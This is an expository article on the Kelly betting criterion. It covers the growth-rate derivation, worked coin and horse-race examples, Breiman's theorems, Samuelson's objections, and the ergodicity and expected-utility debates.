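Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 disregards his chance of dying within a day, which was about one in 10,000 according to mortality tables. Only the first 13 prizes in the St. Petersburg game have probabilities above this threshold, and their combined expected value is 6.5 ducats.

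But every order of a shuffled deck is far less likely than one in 10,000, and one of them is sure to come up. A fixed threshold would also let someone ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million dangers that together are a serious risk. Nicholas Smith defends a modern version in which the threshold varies from one decision to the next. However, his principle only permits people to ignore small probabilities, so it doesn't rule out counting them all and paying a fortune to play.

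Under Buffon's threshold, the all-in bettor in the stopping game could plan for 18 wins in a row, which has a chance of about one in 9,800, but not for 19. If the agent reconsiders after each win, however, the threshold no longer limits its betting. After 18 wins, the next flip still has a 60% chance of success, far too large to ignore, so the agent bets everything again.

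## How does the Kelly criterion set the stake?

The all-in bettor maximizes average wealth and almost always ends with nothing. A bettor who follows the Kelly criterion maximizes the average logarithm of wealth. For the 60/40 coin, this gives the same 20% stake that a log-utility principal wants, but Kelly derived the criterion by asking how fast money grows over a long run of bets, without assuming anything about utility.

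### Turning a product into a sum

Suppose a bettor stakes the same fraction f of current wealth in every round. The chance of winning is p, the chance of losing is q = 1 − p, and each dollar staked earns a profit of b dollars if the bet wins. The number b is the net odds, which is 1 for an even-money bet. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so after T rounds with H wins

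W_T = W₀(1 + bf)^H (1 − f)^(T−H)

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

ln(W_T / W₀) = H ln(1 + bf) + (T − H) ln(1 − f)

Dividing by T gives the average growth per round, which depends only on the stake and the share of rounds won, H/T. By the law of large numbers, that share approaches p as the rounds go on, with probability one. The average growth per round therefore approaches

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f)

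This is the growth rate. It equals the expected change in log wealth in one round, so the stake that maximizes long-run growth also maximizes expected log wealth.

The law of large numbers fixes the growth rate but leaves final wealth very uncertain. In 10,000 flips of the 60/40 coin, the share of heads falls between 59% and 61% about 96% of the time. For a bettor who stakes 20%, that range puts average growth per round between 0.016 and 0.024. After 10,000 rounds, a bettor who saw 61% heads has more than 10³⁵ times as much wealth as one who saw 59%.

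To find the best stake, set the slope of g to zero:

pb/(1 + bf) − q/(1 − f) = 0, which gives f* = p − q/b

The first term is what a slightly larger stake adds through wins, and the second is what it costs through losses. As the stake rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows, so the curve has a single peak. For the 60/40 coin the peak is at 0.6 − 0.4/1 = 0.2. If the edge is zero or negative, the best stake is nothing. (All of this assumes that the bettor knows p, and *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) looks at investors who have to estimate it.)

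Unless the bettor is sure to win, q/b is positive and the Kelly stake is smaller than the chance of winning, as *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out. A bet that wins one time in ten never justifies staking more than a tenth of one's wealth, however large the prize.

The formula can also be written as f* = (pb − q)/b, which is the edge divided by the net odds. The computer scientist Ben Lynn illustrates this in *The Kelly Criterion* with a loaded die that shows a six 20% of the time, where a bet on six pays 5 to 1. The edge is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 = 0.2, the same as for the coin, but the Kelly stake is only 4%. Staking 20% on the die, as on the coin, would shrink a bettor's typical wealth by about 4% a round. At these odds, 20% would be the right stake only if the die showed a six a third of the time.

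### The growth curve

Here is how the stake affects growth on the 60/40 coin, for a bettor who starts with 1.

| Stake | Growth rate g | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Mean wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0150 | 4.50 | 7.24 |
| 20% | 0.0201 | 7.49 | 50.5 |
| 30% | 0.0147 | 4.37 | 339 |
| 40% | −0.0024 | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 50% | −0.0340 | 0.033 | 13,781 |
| 100% | −∞ | 0 | 82.8 million |

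The mean rises all the way down the table, but the median peaks at the Kelly stake. Near that stake, the growth rate curve is fairly flat and almost symmetrical. It crosses zero at a stake of about 38.9% and gets steeper beyond that. The growth rate is −0.54 at a stake of 90%, −1.43 at 99% and −2.35 at 99.9%. It has no lower limit as the stake approaches 100%, because a single loss leaves the bettor with a tenth of their wealth at a 90% stake, a hundredth at 99% and a thousandth at 99.9%.

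Growth disappears at roughly twice the Kelly stake because of the way losses compound. A win and a loss at stake f leave (1 + f)(1 − f) = 1 − f² of the starting wealth, so fluctuations cost about f²/2 per round. The edge adds about 0.2f per round. For small stakes, then,

g(f) ≈ 0.2f − f²/2

At a 20% stake, the edge adds 0.04 to the growth rate and the fluctuations subtract 0.02. Doubling the stake to 40% doubles the first amount to 0.08 but quadruples the second, also to 0.08, so the growth rate falls to zero. The 40% figure is slightly too high because the approximation ignores smaller terms, and the exact stake at which growth reaches zero is 38.9%.

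The approximation is closer for smaller edges. In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, Thorp (2006) considers a coin that wins 53% of the time. The Kelly stake is 6%, and growth stops at a stake of 11.97%. Doubling the money at the Kelly stake takes about 385 bets, compared with about 34 for the 60/40 coin.

If the stake is below the crossing point, wealth eventually grows past any level with probability one. If the stake is above it, wealth shrinks towards zero with probability one, even though every bet is favourable. Thorp notes that when the stake is exactly at the crossing point, wealth swings so widely that it at some point exceeds any given level and at another falls below any positive one.

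### A fair coin with uneven payoffs

The second standard example is a fair coin toss that increases the amount staked by 50% if it lands heads and reduces it by 40% if it lands tails. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) use it in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* to show how far average and typical wealth can diverge. If a bettor stakes everything each round, mean wealth grows by 5% a round. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so typical wealth is multiplied by √0.9, or about 0.949, each round, a loss of 5.1%.

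If the player stakes a fraction f, the growth rate is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²)

Baumann and colleagues show that typical wealth grows fastest at f = 0.25, by about 0.6% a round. At that stake, one head and one tail leave the player with 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125 times the starting money. At f = 0.5, they leave 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 times the starting money, so in this game growth stops at exactly twice the Kelly stake.

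A losing bet here costs only 40% of the stake, so the formula p − q/b doesn't apply directly. In Thorp's version for partial losses, each dollar staked gains b or loses a, and the best stake is the edge divided by ab. For this coin, that is 0.05/(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.25, or 25% of wealth. The original formula gives the same answer when applied to the money the player can lose. Staking 25% of wealth puts 10% of wealth at risk at net odds of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and the formula gives 0.5 − 0.5/1.25 = 0.1.

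Over 1,000 rounds, the median player who stakes 25% each time multiplies the starting money by about 498, while the median player who stakes everything is left with about 10⁻²³ of it. The gamble is therefore a good one for a player who can choose the stake. Lynn complains that popular accounts describe it as a favourable gamble that players are bound to lose, and mention only in passing that the player bets everything each time.

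The best stake also depends on how many coins the player can bet on at once. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) compares playing this game many times in sequence with playing it many times in parallel, and concludes that nobody can judge a single flip without further assumptions. If the player divides all their money equally among 1,000 separate coins each round and pools the results afterwards, the good and bad flips nearly cancel out, and typical wealth grows by almost the full 5% a round. Wealth then fluctuates so little that the player has hardly any reason to hold money back.

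In the earlier example, one coin wins 60% of the time and another wins 59%, both at even odds. An expected-money maximizer bets everything on the first coin. Thorp's formula for simultaneous bets instead gives stakes of about 19.4% of the bankroll on the first coin and 17.3% on the second, each only slightly smaller than it would be if that coin were the only bet.

### Kelly's private wire

Kelly's original problem was about communication. The mathematician Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information and shown that it was the highest rate that coding could reliably achieve. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) wanted to give this rate a meaning in situations where nobody uses a code.

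Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams while the gambler can still bet on them at even money. If the wire never makes a mistake, the gambler bets everything and doubles the money each time. If the wire is right only 60% of the time, each bet is equivalent to a bet on the 60/40 coin. He proved that the gambler's highest possible growth rate, measured in base-2 logarithms, equals the wire's transmission rate. For the 60% wire, this is 0.029 bits per game, or 0.0201 in natural logarithms.

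Kelly acknowledged that betting everything maximizes expected money, but said this would be "little comfort" to a gambler who would probably be broke. He used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. This reason had "nothing to do with the value function" the gambler attached to money.

Kelly described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His profits add up instead of multiplying, so the law of large numbers applies to the money itself. He should bet the whole dollar every week on whatever has the highest expected profit. The best stake on the same coin therefore depends on whether the gambler can reinvest his winnings.

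The Kelly criterion can favour a bet that loses money on average. Suppose horse A wins a race with probability 0.6 and pays even money, horse B wins with probability 0.3 and pays 2 to 1, and horse C wins with probability 0.1 and pays 4 to 1. A dollar bet on B loses ten cents on average. Yet under the Kelly criterion, the gambler bets 30% of their wealth on A and 10% on B, which leaves 1.2, 0.9 or 0.6 times the starting wealth if A, B or C wins, respectively. The growth rate is 0.0267, compared with 0.0201 for the best bet on A alone. The bet on B works as insurance because it pays when A loses, but a gambler maximizing expected money would never make it.

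Kelly proved that, with probability one, a gambler who uses the Kelly stake will eventually get ahead of a gambler who uses any other fixed stake and stay ahead. But he wrote that if the game stops after a set number of bets, whether to bet everything depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. He also noted that he hadn't shown that the Kelly stake beats strategies that vary with time or past results.

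### Breiman's theorems

In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), the statistician Leo Breiman filled the second gap by comparing the Kelly strategy with every other strategy, including those that change the stake in response to earlier wins and losses. He assumed that the same game is repeated independently, that it has finitely many outcomes and that money can be divided into arbitrarily small amounts.

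His result on long-run growth compares the wealth of a Kelly bettor with that of another bettor on the same flips. Each round, the other bettor's shortfall is the amount by which their expected log growth is below the Kelly bettor's. If these shortfalls add up to infinity, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the other's grows to infinity with probability one. The theorem covers strategies that never risk everything, but a bettor who goes broke falls behind too. Any fixed stake other than the Kelly stake has the same shortfall every round, so the shortfalls add up to infinity and the ratio does grow this way.

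If the shortfalls add up to a finite amount, the other bettor can stay ahead forever. Suppose one bettor stakes 40% on the first flip of the 60/40 coin and 20% on every later flip. If the first flip is heads, which happens 60% of the time, this bettor has 1.4 times their starting wealth while the Kelly bettor has 1.2 times, and remains 17% richer forever. If it is tails, the bettor has 0.6 times their starting wealth against the Kelly bettor's 0.8, and remains 25% poorer. The expected ratio of this bettor's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is exactly 1. Breiman proved that for any strategy, the expected value of this ratio in the long run is at most 1.

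The Kelly bettor is sure to pull ahead only of "essentially different" strategies, those whose expected log wealth falls behind the Kelly bettor's by an amount that grows without limit. Thorp (1971), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, warns that other writers went wrong by overlooking this condition.

In his other main theorem, Breiman proved that as a target becomes more distant, the expected number of rounds needed to reach it becomes no larger with the Kelly strategy than with any other. The expected extra time another strategy needs approaches its total shortfall divided by the Kelly growth rate. The bettor who staked 40% on the first flip has a shortfall of 0.0201 + 0.0024 = 0.0225, so that bet adds about 1.1 rounds on average when the target is very distant. This bettor usually ends up ahead, but the delay after a loss outweighs the time saved after a win.

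A bettor who uses the wrong stake throughout takes much longer to reach a target. The expected wait is close to the logarithm of the target, as a multiple of starting wealth, divided by the growth rate. Multiplying wealth by 1,000 takes about 343 rounds at the Kelly stake of 20%, 459 at 10% and 468 at 30%.

The theorem on waiting times also requires that the possible changes in log wealth not all be whole multiples of a common step. If they are, wealth can land only on certain levels, and how far it overshoots the target depends on exactly where the target lies. Breiman notes that for coin tossing, the condition can fail only when the probability of heads is an irrational number, so the 60/40 coin meets it.

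Both theorems are about the long run. With a nearby target or a short deadline, another strategy may do better. A bettor who has to double their money in one flip has a 60% chance if they stake everything and no chance if they stake 20%. Breiman found the strategy that gives the best chance of reaching a given target within a fixed number of coin tosses, and proved that the Kelly strategy's chance approaches that best chance as the number of tosses grows. He couldn't find the fastest strategy for reaching a fixed target. He conjectured that the bettor should use the Kelly stake while their money is below some fraction of the target, and otherwise stake just enough for a win to reach the target.

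Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* extends the results from games with finitely many outcomes to any game whose payoffs have an expected value. The assumption of independence is harder to drop, because a constant stake may no longer give the fastest growth if each result affects the odds of the next. *Beating the Best Constant Rebalancing Portfolio in Long-Term Investment* (2025) develops strategies for such markets that cycle through several stakes.

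### Two readings of the rule

One justification for the Kelly stake is that the bettor has log utility. The number of rounds then doesn't matter, so a principal with log utility wants the agent to stake 20% even if the coin is flipped only once.

Ferguson, in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, proves by backward induction that maximizing expected log wealth one round at a time also maximizes it at the end of the game. After the last round, log wealth is the log of wealth before that round plus ln(1 + f) for a win or ln(1 − f) for a loss, where f is the fraction of wealth staked. The stake affects only the second term, so the best f is the same at every level of wealth. With that f, the last round adds the same amount to expected log wealth whatever happened before it, so the bettor can ignore it when choosing the stake in the round before. The same argument applies to each earlier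 round.

A log-utility bettor doesn't need to look ahead, even if better odds are coming. If one coin wins 51% of the time today and another wins 90% of the time tomorrow, the bettor stakes 2% of their wealth today and 80% tomorrow, whether or not they knew about the second coin in advance.

In one of Ferguson's examples, the bettor doesn't know the chance of winning, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and learns about it only from wins and losses. The estimated chance of winning the first bet is one-half, so a log-utility bettor stakes nothing but watches the result. After a win, the estimate rises to two-thirds, and the bettor stakes a third of their wealth.

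An agent that maximizes expected money over two rounds stakes everything on the first bet, even though that bet has an expected profit of zero. A win would double its money and also suggest that the coin is favorable, so the agent would have twice as much to stake on a better second bet. Its expected final wealth is 4/3 of the starting amount, compared with 7/6 if it waits to see the first result before betting.

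The other justification is growth, because over enough rounds the Kelly bettor's wealth overtakes that of anyone using a different fixed stake, regardless of how either bettor values money. Ziemba (2016) lists this among the rule's good properties, along with reaching large wealth targets quickly and producing the highest median wealth.

The growth and log-utility justifications lead to the same bets when winnings compound. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) explains that when winnings can't be reinvested, a bettor who maximizes growth over time instead acts like someone who is risk-neutral. Suppose Kelly's one-dollar-a-week gambler has $2, including this week's dollar, and is placing his last bet on the 60/40 coin. He would bet the whole dollar if he were maximizing growth over time, but only 40 cents if he had log utility.

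The growth result is mathematical and holds even for principals who don't have log utility. Economists and gamblers have disagreed for decades about whether it gives those principals a reason to want the Kelly stake.

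## Does a long run of bets make the Kelly stake right for everyone?

Over a long series of flips of the 60/40 coin, a bettor who always stakes 20% will almost certainly end up richer than one who always stakes 10% or 40%. The economist Paul Samuelson, the Kelly criterion's best-known critic, never disputed this. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, Samuelson (1971) granted that a bettor who follows the Kelly strategy over a long sequence is "virtually certain" to finish with more money. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*, Samuelson (1979) admitted that whoever maximizes mean log wealth will "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me".

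Samuelson denied that a long run of bets gives everyone a reason to choose the Kelly stake. Someone who maximizes expected utility has to count every outcome, and a strategy that finishes ahead 99 times out of 100 can still be the worse choice if the difference in the hundredth case is large enough. He concluded that the Kelly stake is best only for people with log utility, however many rounds they play. His argument assumes that people should rank gambles by the expected utility of their final wealth. Some of his opponents reject that assumption, while others accept it and say they never made the claim he was refuting.

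### A bet that shrinks typical wealth

Fight Finance's teaching sheet *Geometric and Arithmetic Averages* sets out the investments from Samuelson's 1971 example. Each round, an investor puts everything into one of three options, and a fair coin flip determines the result. The geometric mean is the factor by which typical wealth changes per round. For the riskiest option, it is √(2.70 × 0.30) = 0.90. The last column gives the sure payment that an investor whose utility is the square root of wealth would accept instead of one round.

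| Option | Payment per $1 | Mean | Geometric mean | Sure payment (square-root utility) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | $2.70 or $0.30 | 1.50 | 0.90 | $1.20 |
| Low risk | $1.44 or $0.81 | 1.125 | 1.08 | $1.10 |
| Cash | $1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $1.00 |

Suppose two investors bet on the same 100 coin tosses, one always choosing the high-risk option and the other the low-risk option. The high-risk investor finishes ahead only if at least 62 tosses are heads, a chance of about 1%. Typical wealth falls by 10% a round with the high-risk option and grows by 8% with the low-risk option. But mean wealth after 100 rounds is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times the starting amount with the high-risk option, and only about 130,000 times with the low-risk one.

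An expected-money maximizer therefore takes the high-risk option, and so does the risk-averse investor with square-root utility. For that investor, 100 rounds of the high-risk option are worth as much as a guaranteed 83 million times the starting wealth, compared with about 17,000 times for the low-risk option. The investor makes this choice knowing that there is a 99% chance of ending up behind.

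The choice is less stark if investors can hold some of their money in cash. A log-utility investor would then put about 42% of wealth into the high-risk option each round, and typical wealth would grow by 10% a round. The investor with square-root utility would put in 84%.

### Why more rounds don't change the best stake

The square root is a case of power utility, u(w) = w^γ/γ, where γ is any number up to 1 except 0. Linear utility is the case γ = 1, and lower values of γ mean more aversion to risk. As γ approaches 0, the best stake approaches the best stake for log utility. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) uses this to restate Samuelson's criticism that the Kelly criterion suits one level of risk tolerance among many.

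If a bettor with power utility stakes a fraction f of wealth on each of T independent rounds, and X is again the profit per unit staked, then

E[u(W_T)] = (W₀^γ/γ) × (E[(1 + fX)^γ])^T

The stake appears only inside the second bracket, and the number of rounds is only that bracket's exponent. The stake that is best for one round is therefore also best for a thousand. Backward induction extends the result to plans that vary the stake, because after each round the bettor faces the same problem with a different amount of money.

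For an even-money coin that wins with probability p and loses with probability q, setting the slope to zero gives, for γ below 1,

(1 + f)/(1 − f) = (p/q)^(1/(1−γ))

On the 60/40 coin, this formula gives the following stakes. Linear utility is the limiting case.

| Utility of wealth w | γ | Best stake at every horizon | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 100% | −∞ |
| √w | 1/2 | 38.5% | 0.0011 |
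| ln w | 0 (limit) | 20% | 0.0201 |
| −1/w | −1 | 10.1% | 0.0151 |

In letters to the finance researcher William Ziemba, Samuelson named the last three kinds of investor Tom, Dick and Harriet. Tom has square-root utility, Dick has log utility and Harriet's utility is −1/w. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes their choices when a stock is equally likely to quadruple or to fall to a quarter of its price. Tom puts all his money into the stock, Dick puts in half and Harriet two-ninths. Samuelson argued that Tom and Harriet would harm themselves by copying Dick, and that the harm would not wear off over many rounds.

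The longer the run, the more Tom loses by betting Dick's stake instead of his own. If Tom bets his own stake of 38.5% on the 60/40 coin for 100 rounds, the prospect is worth as much to him as a sure 50.5 times his starting wealth. If he bets Dick's stake of 20%, it is worth as much as a sure 19.8 times his starting wealth. Over 1,000 rounds, betting Dick's stake is worth less than a ten-thousandth as much to Tom as betting his own.

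For Harriet, Dick's stake is exactly as good as not betting. Her utility depends on the average of 1/w, and one round at a 20% stake leaves that average at 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1, where it started. It stays at 1 however long she plays, although her median wealth grows by 2% a round.

People whose utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth are a partial exception. Samuelson found that no fixed stake is optimal for them. They usually do best by betting more boldly than the Kelly bettor when they are poor and more cautiously when they are rich, like the player in the capped coin game. Among fixed stakes, Kelly's may be the best, but over a long enough game infinitely many nearby stakes do about as well.

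### A colleague who wanted a hundred bets

Samuelson had attacked a similar argument in 1963. He had offered his colleagues a bet in which they would win $200 if they called a coin toss correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One of them turned it down because losing $100 would hurt more than winning $200 would please him, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Over 100 bets, he would gain $5,000 on average, and he would come out ahead if he won at least 34, which has a probability of about 99.96%.

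Samuelson thought this was a mistake. Suppose the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. Then after 99 tosses he would want to refuse the last one, whatever the earlier results. The series of 100 is therefore worse for him than a series of 99, which for the same reason is worse than a series of 98, and so on down to no bets. The high probability of winning doesn't make the series acceptable to him, because he could lose up to $10,000 in the remaining cases.

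He also considered a different rule, that of choosing whichever option will more probably leave you better off. Its rankings can be circular. Suppose gamble X has a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $10, and gamble Z has a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $10. By this rule, X is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than Z. Yet Z beats X unless X wins and Z loses, so Z comes out ahead 74% of the time. Anyone who favours the Kelly stake only because it will probably win is using the same kind of rule.

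As Samuelson mentioned in a footnote, the theorem may not apply to someone who would refuse the bet today but accept it when richer, since a long series might make that person richer. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that people who maximize expected utility can consistently accept a long series of good bets while refusing each one alone, and called such behaviour "quite usual". As Hammarlid (2002) explains in *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles*, only people with linear or exponential utility reject the same bets at every level of wealth. Those with linear utility never reject a favourable bet, so Samuelson's condition holds at all wealth levels only for exponential utility.

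Ross's result requires the disutility of heavy losses to stay within bounds. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, points out that Ross's conditions fail for people who become more willing to risk a given sum as they get richer. These people often need more wealth to accept many bets than to accept one. Harriet, for example, would take one of Samuelson's $200-to-$100 bets if she had at least $401, but would need $1,103 to commit to eleven.

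The lunch bets also had a fixed size, whereas a Kelly bettor's stake rises and falls with wealth. A bettor with power utility who dislikes staking 20% of wealth on a coin dislikes it equally at every level of wealth. Samuelson's condition therefore holds, and by his theorem the bettor will reject any number of such bets. Ross's exception therefore doesn't make the Kelly stake more attractive to Harriet.

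Samuelson thought his colleague wanted to spread the risk and should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. That would have kept the most he could lose at $100, whereas a hundred bets of $100 each raised it to $10,000.

### What Kelly's defenders concede

Ziemba agrees with most of Samuelson's objections to the Kelly strategy. He writes that it maximizes expected utility only for log utility, and that nobody should claim it always produces more wealth. He also accepts that a Kelly bettor can lose nearly everything after hundreds of favourable bets, and gives a simulated example.

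His main complaint is that supporters of Kelly had never said otherwise. The economist Michael Stutzer suggested to him that Samuelson was attacking a claim or conjecture in a 1959 article by Henry Latané, and that later readers used the criticism against sounder work. But Ross reports that some people did consider any other strategy irrational because the Kelly strategy almost surely wins in the end, so Samuelson was criticizing a view that people held.

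Ziemba still thinks Tom is making a mistake. He says that positive powers, such as Tom's square root, are "definitely over betting" because they bring more risk and less growth than the Kelly stake. He is right about the risk and the growth, but Tom's stake also makes his mean wealth grow faster, by 7.7% a round on the 60/40 coin compared with 4% at the Kelly stake. Tom can reasonably accept lower growth in typical wealth for a better chance of becoming enormously rich. Ziemba's conclusion follows only if Tom should care about growth and risk but not about the mean.

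Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, made a more modest claim in a passage Ziemba quotes. He thought it reasonable to say that the Kelly strategy does better in the long run, because it eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. But he didn't think this meant that any particular investor with a finite life should choose it. He also agreed that the expected utility of the Kelly strategy may never come close to that of an investor's own best strategy.

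Markowitz then described an investor for whom the Kelly strategy does become optimal as the game gets longer. This investor's utility depends on the growth rate achieved rather than on final wealth.

An investor who judges results by average compound return values the same final wealth less when it takes more rounds to reach. Doubling one's wealth over ten rounds is a growth rate of about 7% a round, but over 1,000 rounds it is only 0.07%. The investor would be pleased with the first result and barely notice the second, although both leave the same amount to spend. Samuelson called maximizing average compound return an arbitrary criterion. Some principals may have such preferences, such as a fund manager whose clients judge performance by annual returns, but there is no mathematical reason anyone must.

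David Luenberger considered preferences over endless sequences of wealth, instead of wealth on a final date, and assumed that changing any finite number of entries in a sequence makes no difference to how good it is. He derived two types of investor from such preferences, one who ranks investments by expected log growth and another who trades off expected log growth against its variance. So even with these preferences, not everyone chooses the Kelly stake. Ziemba accepts that this work has little to do with games that are long but finite. An investor with these preferences would also be indifferent to anything that happened within a human lifetime.

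*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* gives theory and evidence that the Kelly strategy may take a great many plays to pull ahead when investments are risky. On the 60/40 coin, a Kelly bettor, who stakes 20%, needs about 1,050 flips to have a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 10%. The Kelly bettor needs about 290 flips to have the same chance against Tom, who stakes 38.5%, and after 100 flips Tom still has an 18% chance of being ahead.

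### One life or many copies

Ole Peters and colleagues reject Samuelson's starting point. They argue that people shouldn't judge a gamble by averaging over all its possible outcomes, because each person lives through only one sequence of events.

Their argument uses the idea of ergodicity, which comes from physics. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time in a single system equals its expected value, the average over all possible outcomes at one moment. The result of a die roll is ergodic, because one person who rolls a die for years averages 3.5, and so do a million people who each roll once. Wealth in a multiplicative gamble is not ergodic. If a million people each start with 1 and stake everything they have on each of ten flips of the 60/40 coin, about 6,000 of them end up with 1,024 each and the rest have nothing. The average is about 6.2, but the people who went broke can't share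 the winners' money, and anyone who keeps betting this way will eventually go broke too.

Peters wrote in 2011 that an average of this kind assumes "an infinite number of parallel universes", and that anyone who uses it has to justify doing so. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), Peters argued that many puzzles in economics disappear once economists ask whether the quantities they average are ergodic.

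The method is to find a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic and maximize its average growth rate. When winnings compound, the function is the logarithm, which gives the Kelly stake. When winnings add up instead, as for Kelly's gambler who bets one dollar a week, the function is wealth itself. Nobody has to say how much they dislike risk to use this method. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* acknowledges that for compounding bets the result is mathematically the same as Bernoulli's log utility. It counts it as an advantage that people can't choose the function, because they can use an arbitrary utility function to excuse reckless behaviour. Bernoulli had accepted Gabriel Cramer's suggestion of a square root, which is Tom's utility function.

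Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) criticized Peters in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, published in the same journal as his article. According to *Paper by Peter Wakker and Tong Wang published in prestigious journal*, a summary by Erasmus School of Economics, where two of them worked, they traced his work to "elementary misunderstandings".

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The average in their theorem describes one person's preferences about an uncertain future, so expected utility theory doesn't require parallel universes, and the person need not imagine sharing money with copies of themselves.

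The ergodicity argument also relies on a preference. A 20% stake gives the highest average growth over time, but this is a reason to stake 20% only if a bettor should want the highest average growth over time, which Tom and Harriet deny. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, which defends the approach, says that choosing the fastest growth can be understood as preferring more wealth to less when the passage of time reduces uncertainty. But time reduces uncertainty about the average growth rate, while final wealth becomes more and more spread out. Tom also prefers more wealth to less, even though he rejects the goal of fastest growth.

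The approach may still describe people well. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which people chose roughly as if they had log utility when gains and losses compounded and linear utility when they were added. This is evidence against the idea that each person has a single fixed attitude to risk. It also suggests that many principals would want something close to the Kelly stake when their money compounds. Baumann and colleagues apply the same approach to training reinforcement-learning agents.

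### Betting on luck that almost never comes

Recent work has made Paul Samuelson's side of the dispute more exact, but has also raised a new difficulty for it. In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) worked out which portfolios expected-utility maximizers choose over long horizons. They found that an investor with power utility chooses a Kelly portfolio, but one calculated from the wrong odds.

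On the 60/40 coin, a share of heads q that differs from 60% becomes exponentially less likely as the number of flips T grows, with a probability of roughly e^(−I(q)T), where I(q) measures how surprising that share is. But wealth also grows exponentially, so a very lucky share can contribute more to the mean than the typical one. If r(f, q) is the growth rate at stake f when the share of heads is q, a risk-neutral investor's expected wealth grows at the rate

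max over q of [r(f, q) − I(q)]

and the share with the highest value decides the investor's choice. For an all-in bettor that share is 100%, because only a perfect run of heads leaves any money.

An expected-money maximizer therefore bets like a Kelly bettor who is sure that every flip will be heads. Tom's 38.5% would be the Kelly stake for a coin that landed heads 69.2% of the time, and Harriet's 10.1% for one that did so 55.1% of the time. All three bettors know that the true figure is 60%, but only Dick's stake matches it. Tom also knows that the chance of at least 692 heads in 1,000 flips is about one in a billion, but he would be so rich in that case that it determines his stake.

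More complicated preferences can combine both kinds of distortion. Eden and colleagues give an example with a stock that gains 10% with probability 0.95 and loses 80% otherwise, and cash that loses 3% each period. Their investor's utility from wealth w is w − 1/w, which is almost linear for large fortunes but falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Over a long horizon, this investor keeps about 87% of wealth in the stock, compared with about 82% for a Kelly investor and 100% for a risk-neutral one. Someone who watched this investor grow rich could easily mistake them for a risk-neutral person behaving oddly, because the investor holds cash out of fear of losses that almost never happen.

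Eden and colleagues also find that, over a long horizon, an investor with power utility wouldn't give up even a tiny fraction of growth per period for a perfect forecast of how often each outcome will occur. They are open to the view that expected utility theory "may be stretched beyond plausibility" when people apply it to very long horizons, but leave the question to future work. They cite a philosopher, Russell, who regards people driven by negligible chances of enormous rewards as fanatics.

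This is a better challenge to Samuelson's assumption than the one about parallel universes, because it involves choices that many people would find absurd on reflection. But it applies to Harriet's caution as well as to Tom's boldness. Rejecting expected utility doesn't establish the Kelly criterion either, since someone could instead adopt another rule, such as maximizing the chance of reaching a target.

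### The same dispute online

Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, have also debated this question. In *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, Abram Demski responds to SimonM, who had argued that the criterion is about repeated bets and not only about log utility. Demski expected to find that each argument for the Kelly stake relied on a hidden assumption of log utility, but he concluded that most of the arguments were simply bad.

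One argument is that a bettor should plan for the typical outcome. Suppose a bet on a fair coin returns three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails, and someone with $100 stakes half their money on each of 100 flips. Each win doubles their money and each loss halves it, so 50 heads and 50 tails leave $100. But 51 heads leave $400 and 49 leave $25. Each of these outcomes is almost as likely as an even split, and their average is $212.50. The share of heads gets closer to one-half as the number of flips grows, but small differences in that share still have large effects on wealth.

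A reader, John Wentworth, noted that maximizing the median, or any other fixed percentile, also leads to the Kelly stake. Demski replies that these are poor rules in general, because someone who considers only the median doesn't care what happens in the worst 49% of cases.

Repeated betting does not make people with power utility value money logarithmically. A result by the economist Jan Mossin shows that they can treat every bet as if it were their last, as does the formula for Tom and Harriet. Demski had more hope for the idea that a long series of future bets might give almost anyone something like log utility today. For example, someone who needs $5 for the bus and has $2.50 would gladly take a double-or-nothing bet at even odds, so the chance to bet changes what the first $2.50 is worth.

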